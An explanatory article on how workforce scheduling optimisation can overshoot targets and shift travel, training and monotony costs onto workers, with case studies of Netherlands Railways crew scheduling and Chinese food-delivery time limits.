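# Scheduling systems that overachieve their targets, and the costs to workers

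## What it means for a scheduling system to overachieve its target

A workforce scheduling system determines who works where, when and on what. Railways use such systems to set the daily duties of drivers and guards, delivery platforms to match riders with orders, care agencies to plan a visiting carer's round, and shops and restaurants to set next week's shifts. Many of these systems use optimisation, the branch of mathematics for finding the best option within given limits. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, trace the rise of linear programming, one of its main tools, to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to plan large operations on limited budgets, from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

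Somebody has to choose what makes one schedule better than another, such as more trains on time, faster deliveries or a smaller wage bill. The *objective* is the quantity the system must make as large or as small as possible. A *target* is the level of a measure that the people in charge asked for. *Overachievement* means pushing a measure past its target, or past the level those people would have wanted had they known the full cost. The full cost often includes a *spillover cost*, which falls on people whose interests the objective does not count. Two spillover costs are common for workers. *Travel burden* is the time, money and fatigue that a worker spends getting to, from and between jobs, and *training time* is the hours a worker spends gaining or keeping the skills an assignment requires.

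### How a scheduling system works

In 2007 France Telecom, the French telephone company, supplied a planning problem for an operations research contest, and *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026) describes it as a test for current software. A schedule must specify which team each technician joins each day, and which team does each repair, on what day and from what hour. Under the constraints, a team must stay together all day, some tasks must wait for others, technicians are absent on some days, and each job needs enough people with the right skills. The objective is the total completion time of all the jobs, with urgent ones weighted more heavily. A *solver* is a program that searches the permitted schedules for the one with the lowest total. Neither the objective nor the constraints include travel, so two schedules that finish the same jobs at the same times score the same,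 even if one of them sends its technicians back and forth across the region.

Finding the best schedule by hand is impractical with more than a few jobs. Timefold's *Scheduling API concepts*, a guide from a company that sells scheduling software, counts 19,958,418 possibilities for a routing problem with 4 vehicles and 8 visits. Solvers take shortcuts, so "the best schedule" often means the best one found in the time available.

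A *hard constraint* is a rule that every schedule must satisfy, such as that nobody can be in two places at once or that some shifts require a qualification. A *soft constraint* is a rule that the solver may break at a penalty. In the shift-scheduling product that Timefold's *Constraints* documents, giving an employee 300 minutes of work on a day when their limit is 240 adds a penalty of 60 to the score, or 120 if the customer has doubled that rule's weight. The score is a *weighted sum* of these penalties. Hard constraints are not part of the sum and always take priority, so a plan that breaks none of them and has a soft score of −1,000,000 beats a plan that breaks one and has a soft score of 0. If a firm enters workers' preferred hours as a soft constraint, the solver will therefore override them whenever they conflict with a hard one.

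Making a worker's interest a hard constraint protects it only up to the limit the constraint sets. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted schedule over another, and that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" the limit. A rule requiring at least eleven hours' rest between shifts prevents a ten-hour gap but does not favour a fourteen-hour gap over an eleven-hour one.

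People choose the weights. Timefold's *Balancing different optimization goals* leaves the customer to decide how many minutes of overtime equal an extra kilometre of driving: "Only you as a business know what makes the most sense for your business." Giving a goal a weight of 0 removes it from the plan, and not writing the goal down has the same effect. The guide advises customers to rerun their data after each change of weights and check whether another important measure has got worse. This is sensible, but it only catches costs that somebody already measures.

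Some models take much more into account than the France Telecom one. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (Jha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a roster model for an outpatient pain clinic with four objectives: keeping clinicians to their contracted hours, spreading the types of shift fairly, assigning people to days when they are likely to be available, and keeping schedules consistent. The researchers also used a language model to read free-text notes, because requests such as recovery time after a night on call or an early departure for family reasons often appear in notes that ordinary scheduling models ignore. The test used synthetic schedules and notes, so it shows what designers can include in a model but doesn't establish how clinicians would fare.

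### Five plans for one repair team

The figures below are fictitious. The manager of a team of repair engineers wants 90% of calls answered on the day they come in, and has five workable plans to choose from. The last two columns show what must be given up to gain one extra percentage point, compared with the plan in the row above.

| Plan | Calls answered the same day | Travel hours per engineer per week | Training hours per engineer per year | Extra weekly travel hours per added point | Extra yearly training hours per added point |
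|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 5 | 10 | – | – |
| B | 90% | 7 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 95% | 11 | 30 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| D | 98% | 17 | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| E | 99% | 26 | 110 | 9 | 50 |

Between A and B, the team gains 8 points, and each engineer spends 2 more hours a week on travel and 6 more hours a year on training. That is 0.25 travel hours a week and 0.75 training hours a year per point. Between D and E, the team gains 1 point, and each engineer spends 9 more hours a week on travel and 50 more hours a year on training, which is 36 times as much travel and about 67 times as much training per point. In a year of 46 working weeks, the step from D to E takes 464 hours from each engineer, compared with 98 hours for all 8 points between A and B.

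Costs rise like this when the easy calls are handled first. Most faults are common and close to an engineer's route, but the last few are rare and far away. Answering those on the same day requires nearly every engineer to hold nearly every qualification and to drive wherever they are needed. Real costs may rise more gently than these, and only measurement at a given employer can show how steeply.

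Exceeding the 90% target can still be reasonable. If a better route gave the team 93% with plan B's 7 hours of travel and 16 of training, the result would improve without taking more of anyone's time. Plan B would then no longer be *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no schedule improves on it in one goal without being worse in another. Plan C, five points above the target, may also be worthwhile even though it takes more of the workers' time. A manager who knew the hours each plan required, and would accept up to one more hour of weekly travel and three more hours of yearly training for each extra point, would choose C. Plans D and E would require more hours than that manager would accept.

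All five plans in the table are Pareto-efficient, so efficiency alone is not enough to choose between them. Adding goals makes this problem worse, because the probability that a randomly drawn option is Pareto-efficient within its sample approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goals grows, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024).

### Three forms of overachievement

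If the manager tells the solver to maximise same-day calls, it returns plan E, because 99 is more than 98 and the objective doesn't include travel or training. This is *open-ended maximisation*, in which the solver pushes a measure as high, or a cost as low, as the constraints allow. The France Telecom objective is of this kind, and so is any instruction to minimise labour cost. There is no target to exceed, so overachieving here means going past the level that the owners would have paid for (a theorem on omitted goals covers the general case).

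The manager could instead give the solver the 90% target. Goal programming, a family of methods that dates from the 1950s, has a notation for plans that miss or pass a goal. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, writes it with two variables for each goal. If $f(x)$ is the level that plan $x$ reaches and $b$ is the target, then

$$f(x) + n - p = b, \qquad n = \max\{b - f(x),\, 0\}, \quad p = \max\{f(x) - b,\, 0\}.$$

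Here $n$ is the underachievement and $p$ is the overachievement. Plan A has $n = 8$ and $p = 0$, because 82 + 8 = 90. Plan E has $n = 0$ and $p = 9$.

A manager who worries only about falling short will have the solver minimise $n$. But $n$ is 0 for B, C, D and E, so the four plans tie and the solver may return any of them. Ogryczak notes that large practical problems usually have several equally good solutions, and that typical solvers produce one of them "essentially at random". An engineer's week could contain 7 hours of travel or 26, and the model would rate both equally. If the solver returns C, D or E, the result is an *exceeded target*. Breaking the tie in the engineers' favour requires another goal or limit, which can be added in several ways.

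*Multiple Criteria and Goal Programming*, a chapter of Schrage's textbook *Optimization Modeling with LINGO*, treats a tie between solutions as a sign that the modeller has left out a criterion. In one of its staffing problems, a business needs eight people on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday and three on each other day, and everybody works five days in a row. Eight employees are enough. The solver's first answer has five of them start their week on Monday and three on Wednesday, so three people work every weekend. The chapter then adds a small credit for one spare person on each day, and the solver switches to four Monday starters and four Wednesday starters. The wage bill is the same, but spare staff are now spread more evenly over the week, which the chapter counts as an improvement. The criteria did not include weekends off, and one more employee now works every Saturday and Sunday.

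Some methods go past a target by design. In the reference point method, a relative of goal programming, the solver keeps improving a plan that has already reached its targets. Ogryczak's formulation does this by giving $p$ a small reward. This is useful because a solver that stops at the target may miss a chance to improve one goal without worsening another. But when same-day calls are the only goal, any reward for $p$, however small, breaks the four-way tie in favour of plan E. If travel and training were goals too, the formula would also reward hours saved on them, and the outcome would depend on the weights.

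A constant rate per point has another weakness, visible in the last two columns of the table. *The Efficacy of Utility Functions for Multicriteria Hospital Case-Mix Planning* (2023), a paper on how hospitals plan their mix of patients, says the biggest issue with most of these methods is that they penalise deviations at a fixed rate, when the rate should rise as the deviation grows. For the repair team, a fixed rate gives the 91st and 99th points the same penalty, even though the 99th requires eleven times as much travel from each engineer.

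Overachievement can also build up over time. A *ratchet* is a target that managers tighten each time workers meet it. The repair team meets 90% with plan B, so next year's target is 95%. The team meets that with plan C, and the target rises to 98% and then to 99%. No plan exceeds its own year's target, yet after three reviews weekly travel has gone from 7 hours to 26 and yearly training from 16 hours to 110. Laufer and colleagues describe the general problem as a feedback loop in which people use an optimisation repeatedly although its model doesn't account for how one round affects the next, and a decision that is optimal once can do harm when repeated. Software takes part in a ratchet if it computes the new target from last year's results, but a manager can do the same with a spreadsheet.

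Few cases of a scheduling system exceeding its target are well documented. Documenting one requires data on the target, the result and the harm to workers from the same employer, and probably few employers publish all three. Most of the evidence concerns systems that maximise a measure with no fixed target, or employers that raise a target once it is met.

### Software faults and gaming

Plan E may look like a malfunction to the engineer who has to drive it. Laufer and colleagues distinguish values that the modeller specified wrongly from faulty solution steps, such as an approximation that ends up far from the optimum without anyone knowing. An engineer on the road could easily confuse the two. A fault in the repair team's software might return plan D when E was available, or assign an unqualified engineer to a job. Correcting that fault improves the schedule by the model's own standard.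 Overachievement can occur without any such fault, and a stronger solver can make it worse. In this case, a weaker solver that stopped at D would have spared each engineer 9 hours of travel a week.

The formula also doesn't show what its designers knew. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and ends up with a supplier whose factory is dangerous. Leaving the factory's conditions out of the model was careless if the designer didn't know about them, and deliberate if the designer did. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about the people involved. Likewise, "maximise same-day calls" could come from a manager who never thought about travel or from one who decided that the engineers would bear it.

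When workers game a measure, they improve the number without improving the service. An engineer might mark a call as answered at five o'clock and do the repair the next morning. Under plan E, by contrast, customers do get their same-day visits, and engineers do the driving. The two problems can make each other worse, though, because a ratchet gives workers a reason to game the measure, and the gamed results go into the next target. If enough engineers close their calls early, the manager sees 98% and sets it as the following year's target, even though some of those repairs were counted before they were done. Engineers who report honestly then have to drive more to make up the difference.

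## Netherlands Railways: punctual trains, monotonous work and a strike

In 2001 Netherlands Railways (NS), the main Dutch passenger operator, reorganised its crews' work to make trains more punctual, and the crews went on strike. NS later used the same scheduling software to build a plan that gave crews more varied work. The fullest account is *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004). Its figures are unusually detailed, but four of its five authors had ties to the companies involved and were reporting on a system they had helped to build. Abbink and Kroon worked for NS, Timmer for ORTEC, a consultancy that helped to develop the new plan, and Fischetti for Double-Click, which made the software.

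NS then had more than 3,000 drivers and 3,500 conductors at 29 depots, and ran about 5,000 trains each workday. A *duty* is one person's work for one day. It starts and ends at the same depot, which limits the travel burden, and includes a meal break. Planners built duties mostly by hand until 2000, when NS began to use TURNI, a program that generates them.

### Why fewer train changes reduce delays

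On 10 June 2001 NS introduced rules under which each crew member would work on fewer routes and, in principle, change trains only at the meal break. The rules became known as "Church Circles" (*rondjes om de kerk*), which Breugem (2020), in *Crew Planning at Netherlands Railways*, describes as a mocking reference to repetitive work.

The aim was to stop delays spreading from one train to another. Suppose a driver is due to bring in one train at 10:00 and take out another at 10:10. If the first train is 15 minutes late, the second leaves at least 5 minutes late, and its conductor may then be late for a third. NS counted a train as late if it arrived more than 3 minutes behind schedule, so one delay could make several trains count as late. If the driver and conductor stay with the first train, its delay has fewer ways to spread. Management also expected crews who knew their own lines well to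 give passengers better service.

Giving crews more time to change trains also stops delays from spreading, but NS has to pay them for that time. Under the rules for 2004, NS allowed 25 minutes for a change, and it planned to cut this to 20 because its analyses predicted only a minor loss of punctuality. Keeping a crew on one route protects punctuality without the extra paid time, but it makes the work more monotonous.

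### Why the crews went on strike

Workers began striking before the new rules took effect. Eurofound (2000), the EU agency that studies working conditions, reported wildcat strikes in September 2000 against management's plans to streamline the organisation. According to the Dutch economics journal ESB, the unions had already more or less approved the plan to reduce delays, but no single union represented much of the staff, and many employees opposed the plan through the VVMC, an independent union of drivers and conductors. When the details became clear in early 2001, crews struck for several days.

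Mediation failed, but on 23 April 2001 the two sides reached an agreement. The Church Circles would start in June, but the Works Council, which represents the company's employees, could develop an alternative. If management refused it, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Members of the largest rail union rejected the deal in May, as Eurofound reported, but management and two other unions signed it anyway.

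The main complaint was monotony. Conductors also objected that the rules concentrated the existing danger from aggressive passengers on fewer people. Aggression was mostly a problem in the Randstad, the urban west of the country. Because each depot was confined to a few routes, crews from a handful of depots did all the work on the worst lines. The depot in The Hague, for example, staffed the entire line through Zoetermeer. Some employees also suspected that management was preparing to privatise unprofitable lines.

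Abbink and colleagues give no numerical punctuality target for the Church Circles and no punctuality figure for the period when they were in force, so it is impossible to say whether management exceeded a target. The record does show that management pursued one measure, punctuality, through rules that burdened the crews, and learned how much the crews minded only after they went on strike.

### What management decided and what TURNI decided

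NS used TURNI to generate the duties under the Church Circles and later under the rules that replaced them. Management set the first rules, and the program searched for the cheapest schedule that satisfied them.

TURNI uses a *set covering model*, in which every trip must belong to at least one of the chosen duties. Number the trips $t = 1, \ldots, T$ and the possible duties $d = 1, \ldots, D$. Let $x_d$ be 1 if the schedule uses duty $d$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model is

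$$\min \sum_{d=1}^{D} \text{cost}_d\, x_d$$

subject to

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} a_{t,d}\, x_d \ge 1 \quad \text{for every trip } t,$$

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} b_{c,d}\, x_d \le u_c \quad \text{for every additional rule } c.$$

Here $a_{t,d}$ is 1 if duty $d$ includes trip $t$, so the first constraint makes sure every trip has a driver (or a conductor, in a separate run). The second constraint covers rules about combinations of duties, usually all the duties at one depot. Duty $d$ contributes $b_{c,d}$ to rule $c$, which has limit $u_c$. The costs mainly count duties, so the program is designed to run the timetable with as few as possible. They can also include penalties for undesirable features, such as an unfair division of work.

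One depot-level rule limits the average length of a duty. If $l_d$ is the length of duty $d$, $k_d$ is its depot and $L$ is the highest permitted average, then for each depot $k$

$$\sum_{d:\,k_d = k} (l_d - L)\, x_d \le 0.$$

With $L = 8$ hours, a 9-hour duty contributes +1 and two 7.5-hour duties contribute −0.5 each. The total is 0, so the depot may have all three. A limit on aggression can take the same form. If at most 20% of a depot's hours may be on difficult lines, an 8-hour duty with 3 hours on those lines is 1.4 hours over its share, which the depot's other duties must offset.

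TURNI applies rules about a single duty earlier, when it generates the candidates. A rule against changing trains outside the meal break would therefore keep the program from ever considering the more varied duties, however the costs were adjusted later.

TURNI typically examines several million potential duties in a run. For one Tuesday with 14,678 driver trips, it found a schedule with 971 duties after about four hours and one with 965 after nearly fifteen. Like other solvers, it takes shortcuts, but the crews objected to the rules, and nothing in the account suggests that they struck because of a fault in the search.

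### How staff helped to write the new rules

The Works Council hired ORTEC and Basis&Beleid, a consultancy with experience of social and political conflicts. In the first months, the organisers held discussions with 700 people from all the depots, who named many problems and most consistently asked for more variety. The organisers then selected 300 people at random and divided them into four groups of 75, which met several times for two-day working conferences.

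Analysts turned the preferences from these conferences into model parameters, ran TURNI and brought the results back for discussion. They did this hundreds of times. At first they compared the plans on the number of duties, the number of train changes, and the number of routes and train types at each depot. Staff could see, for instance, how many extra duties a proposal for more variety would require.

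The process produced five main alternatives, and on 22 May 2002 the Works Council chose one called "Sharing Sweet and Sour" (*Lusten en Lasten Delen*). Management accepted it after long negotiations over the details, including the values of several parameters. The staff therefore strongly influenced what the model counted, but they did not set the final limits alone.

"Sweet" work included varied routes and Intercity trains. "Sour" work was mainly on old trains and on lines with a lot of passenger aggression. The new rules set a minimum number of routes for each depot and a maximum share of its work on difficult lines. They also limited the standard deviation of these shares, a measure of how far depots typically are from the average. Without this limit, one depot could do its maximum share of difficult work while another did none.

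Crews from The Hague still did most of the work on the Zoetermeer line, but crews from Eindhoven, Heerlen and Venlo now did some of it. This relieved the crews in The Hague but gave the others a new burden. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some depots could also end up with less of the sweet work than before, and write that the model relies on solidarity among the depots.

### Measuring monotony

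To limit monotony, the planners needed a number for it. They divided the network into routes and defined *repetition-in-duty* (RID) as

$$\text{RID}_d = \frac{\text{number of routes in duty } d}{\text{number of different routes in duty } d}.$$

A higher value means more repetition. The average over all duties had to be below 2.7, and the average at each depot below 3.0.

van Rossum (2025), in *Optimising Fair Work Allocation*, gives an example of a Rotterdam duty that can be worked out by hand. The driver or guard goes from Rotterdam to Utrecht, on to Amsterdam, back to Utrecht, out to Nijmegen, back to Utrecht and home to Rotterdam. If each pair of stations is one route, whatever the direction, the duty has six routes, of which three are different: Rotterdam–Utrecht, Utrecht–Amsterdam and Utrecht–Nijmegen. Its RID is 6/3 = 2. Three return trips between Rotterdam and Utrecht would also make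 six routes, but only one different one, so the RID would be 6/1 = 6.

The limits apply to averages, so they do not rule out the second duty. A depot with one duty at 6 and four at 2 has an average of 14/5 = 2.8, which is within its limit of 3.0. A duty's RID also depends on how the planners divide the network into routes. If they counted each direction of a line as a separate route, the three return trips between Rotterdam and Utrecht would have an RID of 6/2 = 3 instead of 6, although the work would be the same.

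### Savings, punctuality and the price of variety

The new rules took effect on 15 December 2002. For the 2004 timetable, NS increased the total workload by about 3.2% to run more trains, and the planners covered it with only 1.2% more duties. This initially saved about 2%, worth over $7 million a year. Management, which had set a target of 1%, gave back part of the saving to make the schedules more acceptable to the crews, leaving a saving of 1.2%, or about $4.8 million a year.

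The managers saved about one percentage point more than their target and used roughly four-fifths of the excess to create better duties. The model did not require this, and a TURNI schedule that simply minimised the number of duties would have kept the whole saving.

The target for 2005 was much higher, at a further 3.5%. NS expected about 1 percentage point to come from more efficient schedules and 2.5 from relaxing some of the rules, including the 25 minutes for changing trains. NS had raised the target after meeting it, though two years of targets are too few to establish a ratchet.

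Average punctuality rose gradually from about 80% to about 85% after the new rules began. NS was also introducing more reliable trains, and the government was paying for more track maintenance, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown. But punctuality improved while crews were working on more routes, which makes it hard to argue that the Church Circles were necessary for punctual trains.

Variety also had drawbacks. Drivers may drive only on routes and types of train for which they hold a licence, so they had to extend their route knowledge before the new rules could start. The objective doesn't include this training time, and Abbink and colleagues don't say how many hours it took. Traffic controllers complained as well, because the more complex duties were harder to rebuild after a serious disruption. A blocked line would mostly have affected the crews who worked on that line under Church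 Circles, whereas under the new duties those crews are soon due elsewhere.

### Complaints under the new rules

According to Abbink and colleagues, the start went smoothly and the only negative comments came from traffic control. But the NU.nl news report *Nieuw dienstrooster NS zwaar onder vuur* describes unrest among crews in Heerlen, Rotterdam, The Hague, Nijmegen and Amsterdam over a roster due to start on 15 December. The article is undated, and its details fit late 2002 or late 2003. A union official said that even the Church Circles had been better designed, and that more than a hundred employees in the north and east had been left without work. A Works Council spokesperson said that NS had fed "cold" data into a computer and that "the computer has beaten the human". NS replied that the employees' wishes were in the computer, and that people were now unhappy because the company was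 keeping to the agreement.

The reply may well have been accurate, but a roster can satisfy every norm that staff negotiated and still be one they dislike. Crews did not dislike automation itself. Hartog, Huisman and colleagues (2009), in *Decision support for crew rostering at NS*, generated rosters for a group of conductors, who preferred them to the ones they had made by hand, though this was only one group.

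Crews again feared a return to Church Circles in 2016, when they saw their work for the 2017 timetable. They briefly stopped work at Amsterdam Central, and Haarlems Dagblad's *Toch meer variatie in werk voor NS’ers* reports that NS denied bringing the old system back but admitted that the work had too little variety. A court in Breda then barred a planned drivers' strike until 6 January 2017. According to NU.nl's *Grote opkomst bij werkoverleg conducteurs NS*, NS promised new schedules for drivers in April and for conductors in June, and crews argued that driving fixed routes made them lose concentration. If they were right, monotonous work is unsafe as well as unpleasant.

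### A fair depot can have unfair rosters

Part of the difficulty is that the rules apply to depots, and one person's work can differ greatly from the depot's average. Koot (2023) explains in *An ALNS Heuristic for the Dynamic Railway Crew Planning Problem* that crews at each depot assign the duties among themselves, often by seniority. A depot could therefore meet every norm while its newest employees did most of the sour work.

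van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022), in *Operational Railway Crew Scheduling with Equity Concerns*, measured the gap between depot and individual with data on 219 guards at Utrecht, the largest depot, over seven weeks in 2021. They set three rules for each guard: an average duty of at most 7.5 hours, at least 30% of the time on "type-A" work (mainly Intercity trains) and at most 18% on work with a higher risk of aggression. The averages for the depot were 7.2 hours, 32% and 16%, so it met all three. But when their model built duties without considering what each guard had already done, only 72% of the guards' rosters met the rule on length, 69% the rule on type-A work and 65% the rule on aggression.

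They then made the model take past work into account. For a rule with a minimum $LB_j$, a guard whose average so far is $x$ gets a score of

$$f_j(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \alpha_j \cdot \frac{LB_j - x}{LB_j}\right\}.$$

The larger a guard's score, the more weight the model puts on giving that guard the missing kind of work. With $\alpha_j = 3{,}000$, a guard with 24% type-A work against a minimum of 30% has a score of 3,000 × 6/30 = 600, while a guard at 31% has a score of 0. With this correction, the shares of rosters that met the rules rose to 97%, 90% and 76%. The researchers note that the formula does not protect a guard who is just above the minimum, so the model may give that person unattractive work next. *Dynamic Railway Crew Planning with Fairness over Time* (2022) reports that in later tests with up to 572 crew members, the method satisfied the individual rules for 95.2% of employees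 on average.

Fairness between individuals may require more staff. Van der Vlis (2024) tested this on part of the Dutch network in *Railway crew planning with fairness considerations*. In most experiments, fairness improved by a larger percentage than efficiency fell. His measure left out the rest time between duties, so a roster could score well and still be tiring.

### Fairness can be overachieved too

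A good roster depends on the order of the duties as well as on equal shares of sweet and sour work. Breugem distinguishes *fairness*, which is how equally work is divided among groups, from *attractiveness*, which includes rest between duties and variety within the week. NS crews work in *roster groups*, whose members rotate through the same roster, so everyone in a group eventually does the same work, but the work still differs between groups.

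Breugem studied four cases at the Utrecht depot, each with three groups of guards. He measured unfairness by the gaps between groups on five attributes: duty length, type-A work, aggression, work on double-decker trains (which have many stairs) and repetition. Using the cap method, he set a limit on unfairness and found the most attractive rosters within it, then repeated this with tighter limits until no roster could satisfy them.

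In almost all the cases, the first quarter of the possible improvement in fairness caused almost no loss of attractiveness. The first 65% of the improvement caused between 8% and 41% of the total loss, depending on the case, so the last 35% caused between 59% and 92%. The repair team's fictitious plans showed the same pattern, but these rosters were built from real duties.

The loss was greatest for groups that worked a mixture of early, late and night duties, while groups that worked only late and night duties lost little or even gained. The mixed groups had already accepted irregular hours, and their flexibility made it easiest for the model to assign them the awkward duties, so a measure meant to protect workers had the side effect of harming these groups.

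Breugem warns decision makers not to "over-optimize" fairness. The usual procedure makes this likely, because planners first divide the duties among the groups as fairly as possible and only then arrange them into rosters. At best, this produces the fairest possible rosters, even if they are unattractive. His results depend on the penalties used to score attractiveness, and he notes that only the employees can say whether they would consider the uneven loss unfair.

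### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 van Rossum described Sharing Sweet and Sour as still in force at depot level. NS applies the rules several months ahead, to duties for a typical week. Engineering work and timetable changes then alter the duties, so the work crews actually do may no longer meet the norms. Frequent roster changes also make it hard for crews to plan their private lives. Who meets aggressive passengers is still a serious question, since guards experience more than 1,000 serious incidents a year.

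NS was considering a different process. Each employee would receive a roster of *templates* months in advance. A template gives the place and the hours when the employee may have to work, but not the trains. Planners would fill in the duties a few weeks before the day and apply the fairness rules to each person over the whole period. Crews would no longer have their rosters revised, but they would have to keep more time free than they work, because a template is usually somewhat longer than a duty. In the Utrecht test, van Rossum and colleagues added half an hour at each end.

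NS does not appear to have announced a decision on the new process by October 2026. A national strike stopped nearly all its trains in September 2026, but Hart van Nederland's *Landelijke ov-staking woensdag* reports that the strike was a protest against government plans to cut unemployment and disability benefits.

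## Food delivery in China: time limits that kept shrinking

Food delivery riders in China work to a time limit that changes with every order. In 2020 an engineer at Meituan, the largest platform, called the method for setting it a trade secret, whereas crews at Netherlands Railways could read the rules they objected to. The engineer was speaking to Renwu, a magazine run by a state-owned publisher. Renwu's reporters investigated for six months and interviewed about 30 riders. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about labour in China, translated the article as "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". Riders described limits so short that they could meet them only by speeding, running red lights and riding against the traffic.

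Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98% of China's food delivery market, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). Ele.me has since become Taobao Flash Shopping. Both companies use *dedicated riders*, who belong to a local delivery station and work fixed shifts, and *gig riders*, who sign up through an app and can turn down orders. In 2020, a gig rider who was one minute late lost half the fee. If more than about 3% of a dedicated rider's orders were late, the station's rating could fall, and its managers could lose pay as well.

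### How Meituan assigns orders and sets the limit

When a customer orders a meal, Meituan's system looks for the nearest rider with the most direct route. It then usually adds other orders to make a batch of three to five. Each order has two stops, the restaurant and the customer, so a rider with five orders has ten stops. For each order, half of all possible sequences would have the rider deliver the meal before collecting it, which leaves

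$$\frac{10!}{2^5} = 113{,}400$$

workable sequences for one rider. Renwu reported that the system could assign 10,000 orders to 10,000 riders in one second.

Batching orders saves money. Late in 2017, Meituan's engineers wrote that their improvements let four riders do work that had needed five. They listed efficiency, experience and cost as the measures they optimised, but not riders' safety. Riders were the obvious place to save money. Caixin reported in *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) that they cost Meituan 41 billion yuan in 2019, or 74.8% of its revenue from food delivery.

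But batching orders also spreads delays, much as a late driver did on the Dutch railways. If the first restaurant is ten minutes slow, every later stop is delayed by ten minutes. One rider told Renwu that after a long wait for a hospital lift in Beijing, his next six orders were all late.

Meituan explained its time limits a year after the investigation. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company said that it makes four estimates and always uses the longest:

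$$L = \max\{t_{\text{model}},\; t_{\text{city}},\; t_{\text{steps}},\; t_{\text{distance}}\}$$

Here $t_{\text{model}}$ comes from a machine learning model that uses the order's details and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". One reflects the city's geography and traffic, one adds up how long each step typically takes (cooking, collecting and delivering), and one depends mainly on distance. If the estimates are 34, 31, 36 and 30 minutes, the rider gets 36.

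Using the longest of the four estimates protects riders when one of the other three is too low. It protects them much less if all four come from records of past trips, because faster riding then shortens them all.

Customers see a different delivery time from the one riders see. A screenshot in Renwu's article shows an expected arrival of 19:12 on the customer's phone and a deadline of 19:45 on the rider's. A rider can therefore arrive half an hour before the deadline and still face an angry customer.

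Station managers also override the software. Jin Zhuangzhuang (a pseudonym), who ran a Meituan station for three years, told Renwu that the system stopped sending orders to a rider who already had 12. In bad weather he could assign more by hand, and a rider could end up with as many as 26. A manager at Ele.me said such interventions were meant to make every rider work at the limit of their speed and ability. Both platforms also ranked their stations each year, and those in the bottom 10% of a region risked closure. Some stations are always in the bottom 10%, however fast they all are, so this rule could have pushed delivery times down even without an algorithm.

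### From 60 minutes to 38

Jin remembered Meituan sending his station three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019. The maximum time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. In October 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing got a 30-minute limit for a 2 km delivery. His shortest limit for that distance had previously been 32 minutes. A Meituan rider in Chongqing saw the limit for similar trips drop from 50 minutes to 35.

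These are the memories of a few people, and Renwu doesn't give the platforms' own records of the limits. The magazine reported that the industry's average delivery time fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019, and Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) repeats the figure. Part of that fall may have put no extra burden on riders, since better routes and more restaurants near each customer shorten trips without anyone riding faster.

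When a rider has 38 minutes to deliver an order 3 km away, the ride itself takes about 7 minutes at 25 km/h, the legal maximum for an electric scooter. The rest goes on waiting for the food, finding the entrance, waiting for a lift and delivering the other orders in the batch. Riders control very little of this. One waited 40 minutes while a restaurant simmered a soup, and another described waiting 10 to 15 minutes for the only service lift in a 74-storey tower. Riders can make up time only on the road, and even there they gain little. At 40 km/h, a typical top speed for the scooters Renwu asked about, 3 km takes 4.5 minutes, which saves less than 3. A rider in the suburbs of Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved him 5 minutes per delivery.

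Some time limits were based on illegal routes from the start. Riders showed Renwu routes that ran against the traffic for nearly 2 km, and one video blogger who tried the job found that Meituan's navigation gave her walking directions. It calculated the time allowed from the shortest route, regardless of the direction of traffic. The fault was in the model, which treated scooters as pedestrians, and Meituan could have corrected it without changing the objective.

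### How the ratchet works

The time limits also create a feedback loop. Riders break traffic rules to avoid being late, and the platform uses their faster trips to estimate how long a delivery takes. This makes the next limit shorter, so riders must break more rules to meet it.

The loop needs riders to finish early, and they have a reason to. A slow kitchen or a full lift can take several minutes at any time, so a careful rider tries to have some in hand. Suppose riders aim to finish $m$ minutes before the limit $L_n$, and the platform sets the next limit $b$ minutes above the average recorded trip. Then

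$$L_{n+1} = (L_n - m) + b = L_n - (m - b).$$

The time limit falls in each round where riders want more slack than the platform allows. In this fictitious example, a lawful trip takes 35 minutes on average, riders want 8 minutes of slack, and the platform allows 5.

| Round | Limit (minutes) | Average recorded trip | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 37 |
| 2 | 37 | 29 | 34 |
| 3 | 34 | 26 | 31 |

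After three rounds, the limit is 31 minutes, 4 minutes less than a trip takes when the rider obeys the law, although no manager chose that number. A rider who goes back to obeying the law will now usually be late, and one person's slower trips barely raise the average. The limit stops falling when riders can't go any faster. If their best average is 24 minutes, the limit settles at 29.

Caixin described this "vicious cycle" two days after Renwu's article appeared, and a later official document supports the account. *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's May 2025 reply to a local legislator's proposal, addresses public concern that traffic violations kept shortening the estimated times. It reports that platforms had removed from the data their algorithms use trips that were obviously too fast or involved violations, so the data had presumably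 included such trips before.

Removing these trips should make the time limits shrink more slowly, but it works only for trips that somebody can identify. If a rider runs two red lights unseen and saves three minutes, the record of the trip will look normal.

It is unclear how much of the fall from 60 to 38 minutes came from this loop. Jin learned of the cuts through company notices, and steps of 15 and 7 minutes look more like management decisions than a model slowly adjusting to new data. Managers may have looked at the recorded trips and decided that riders could go faster, in which case both people and software contributed to the cuts. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has studied riders since 2017, told Renwu that the programmers carry out rules the platform makes.

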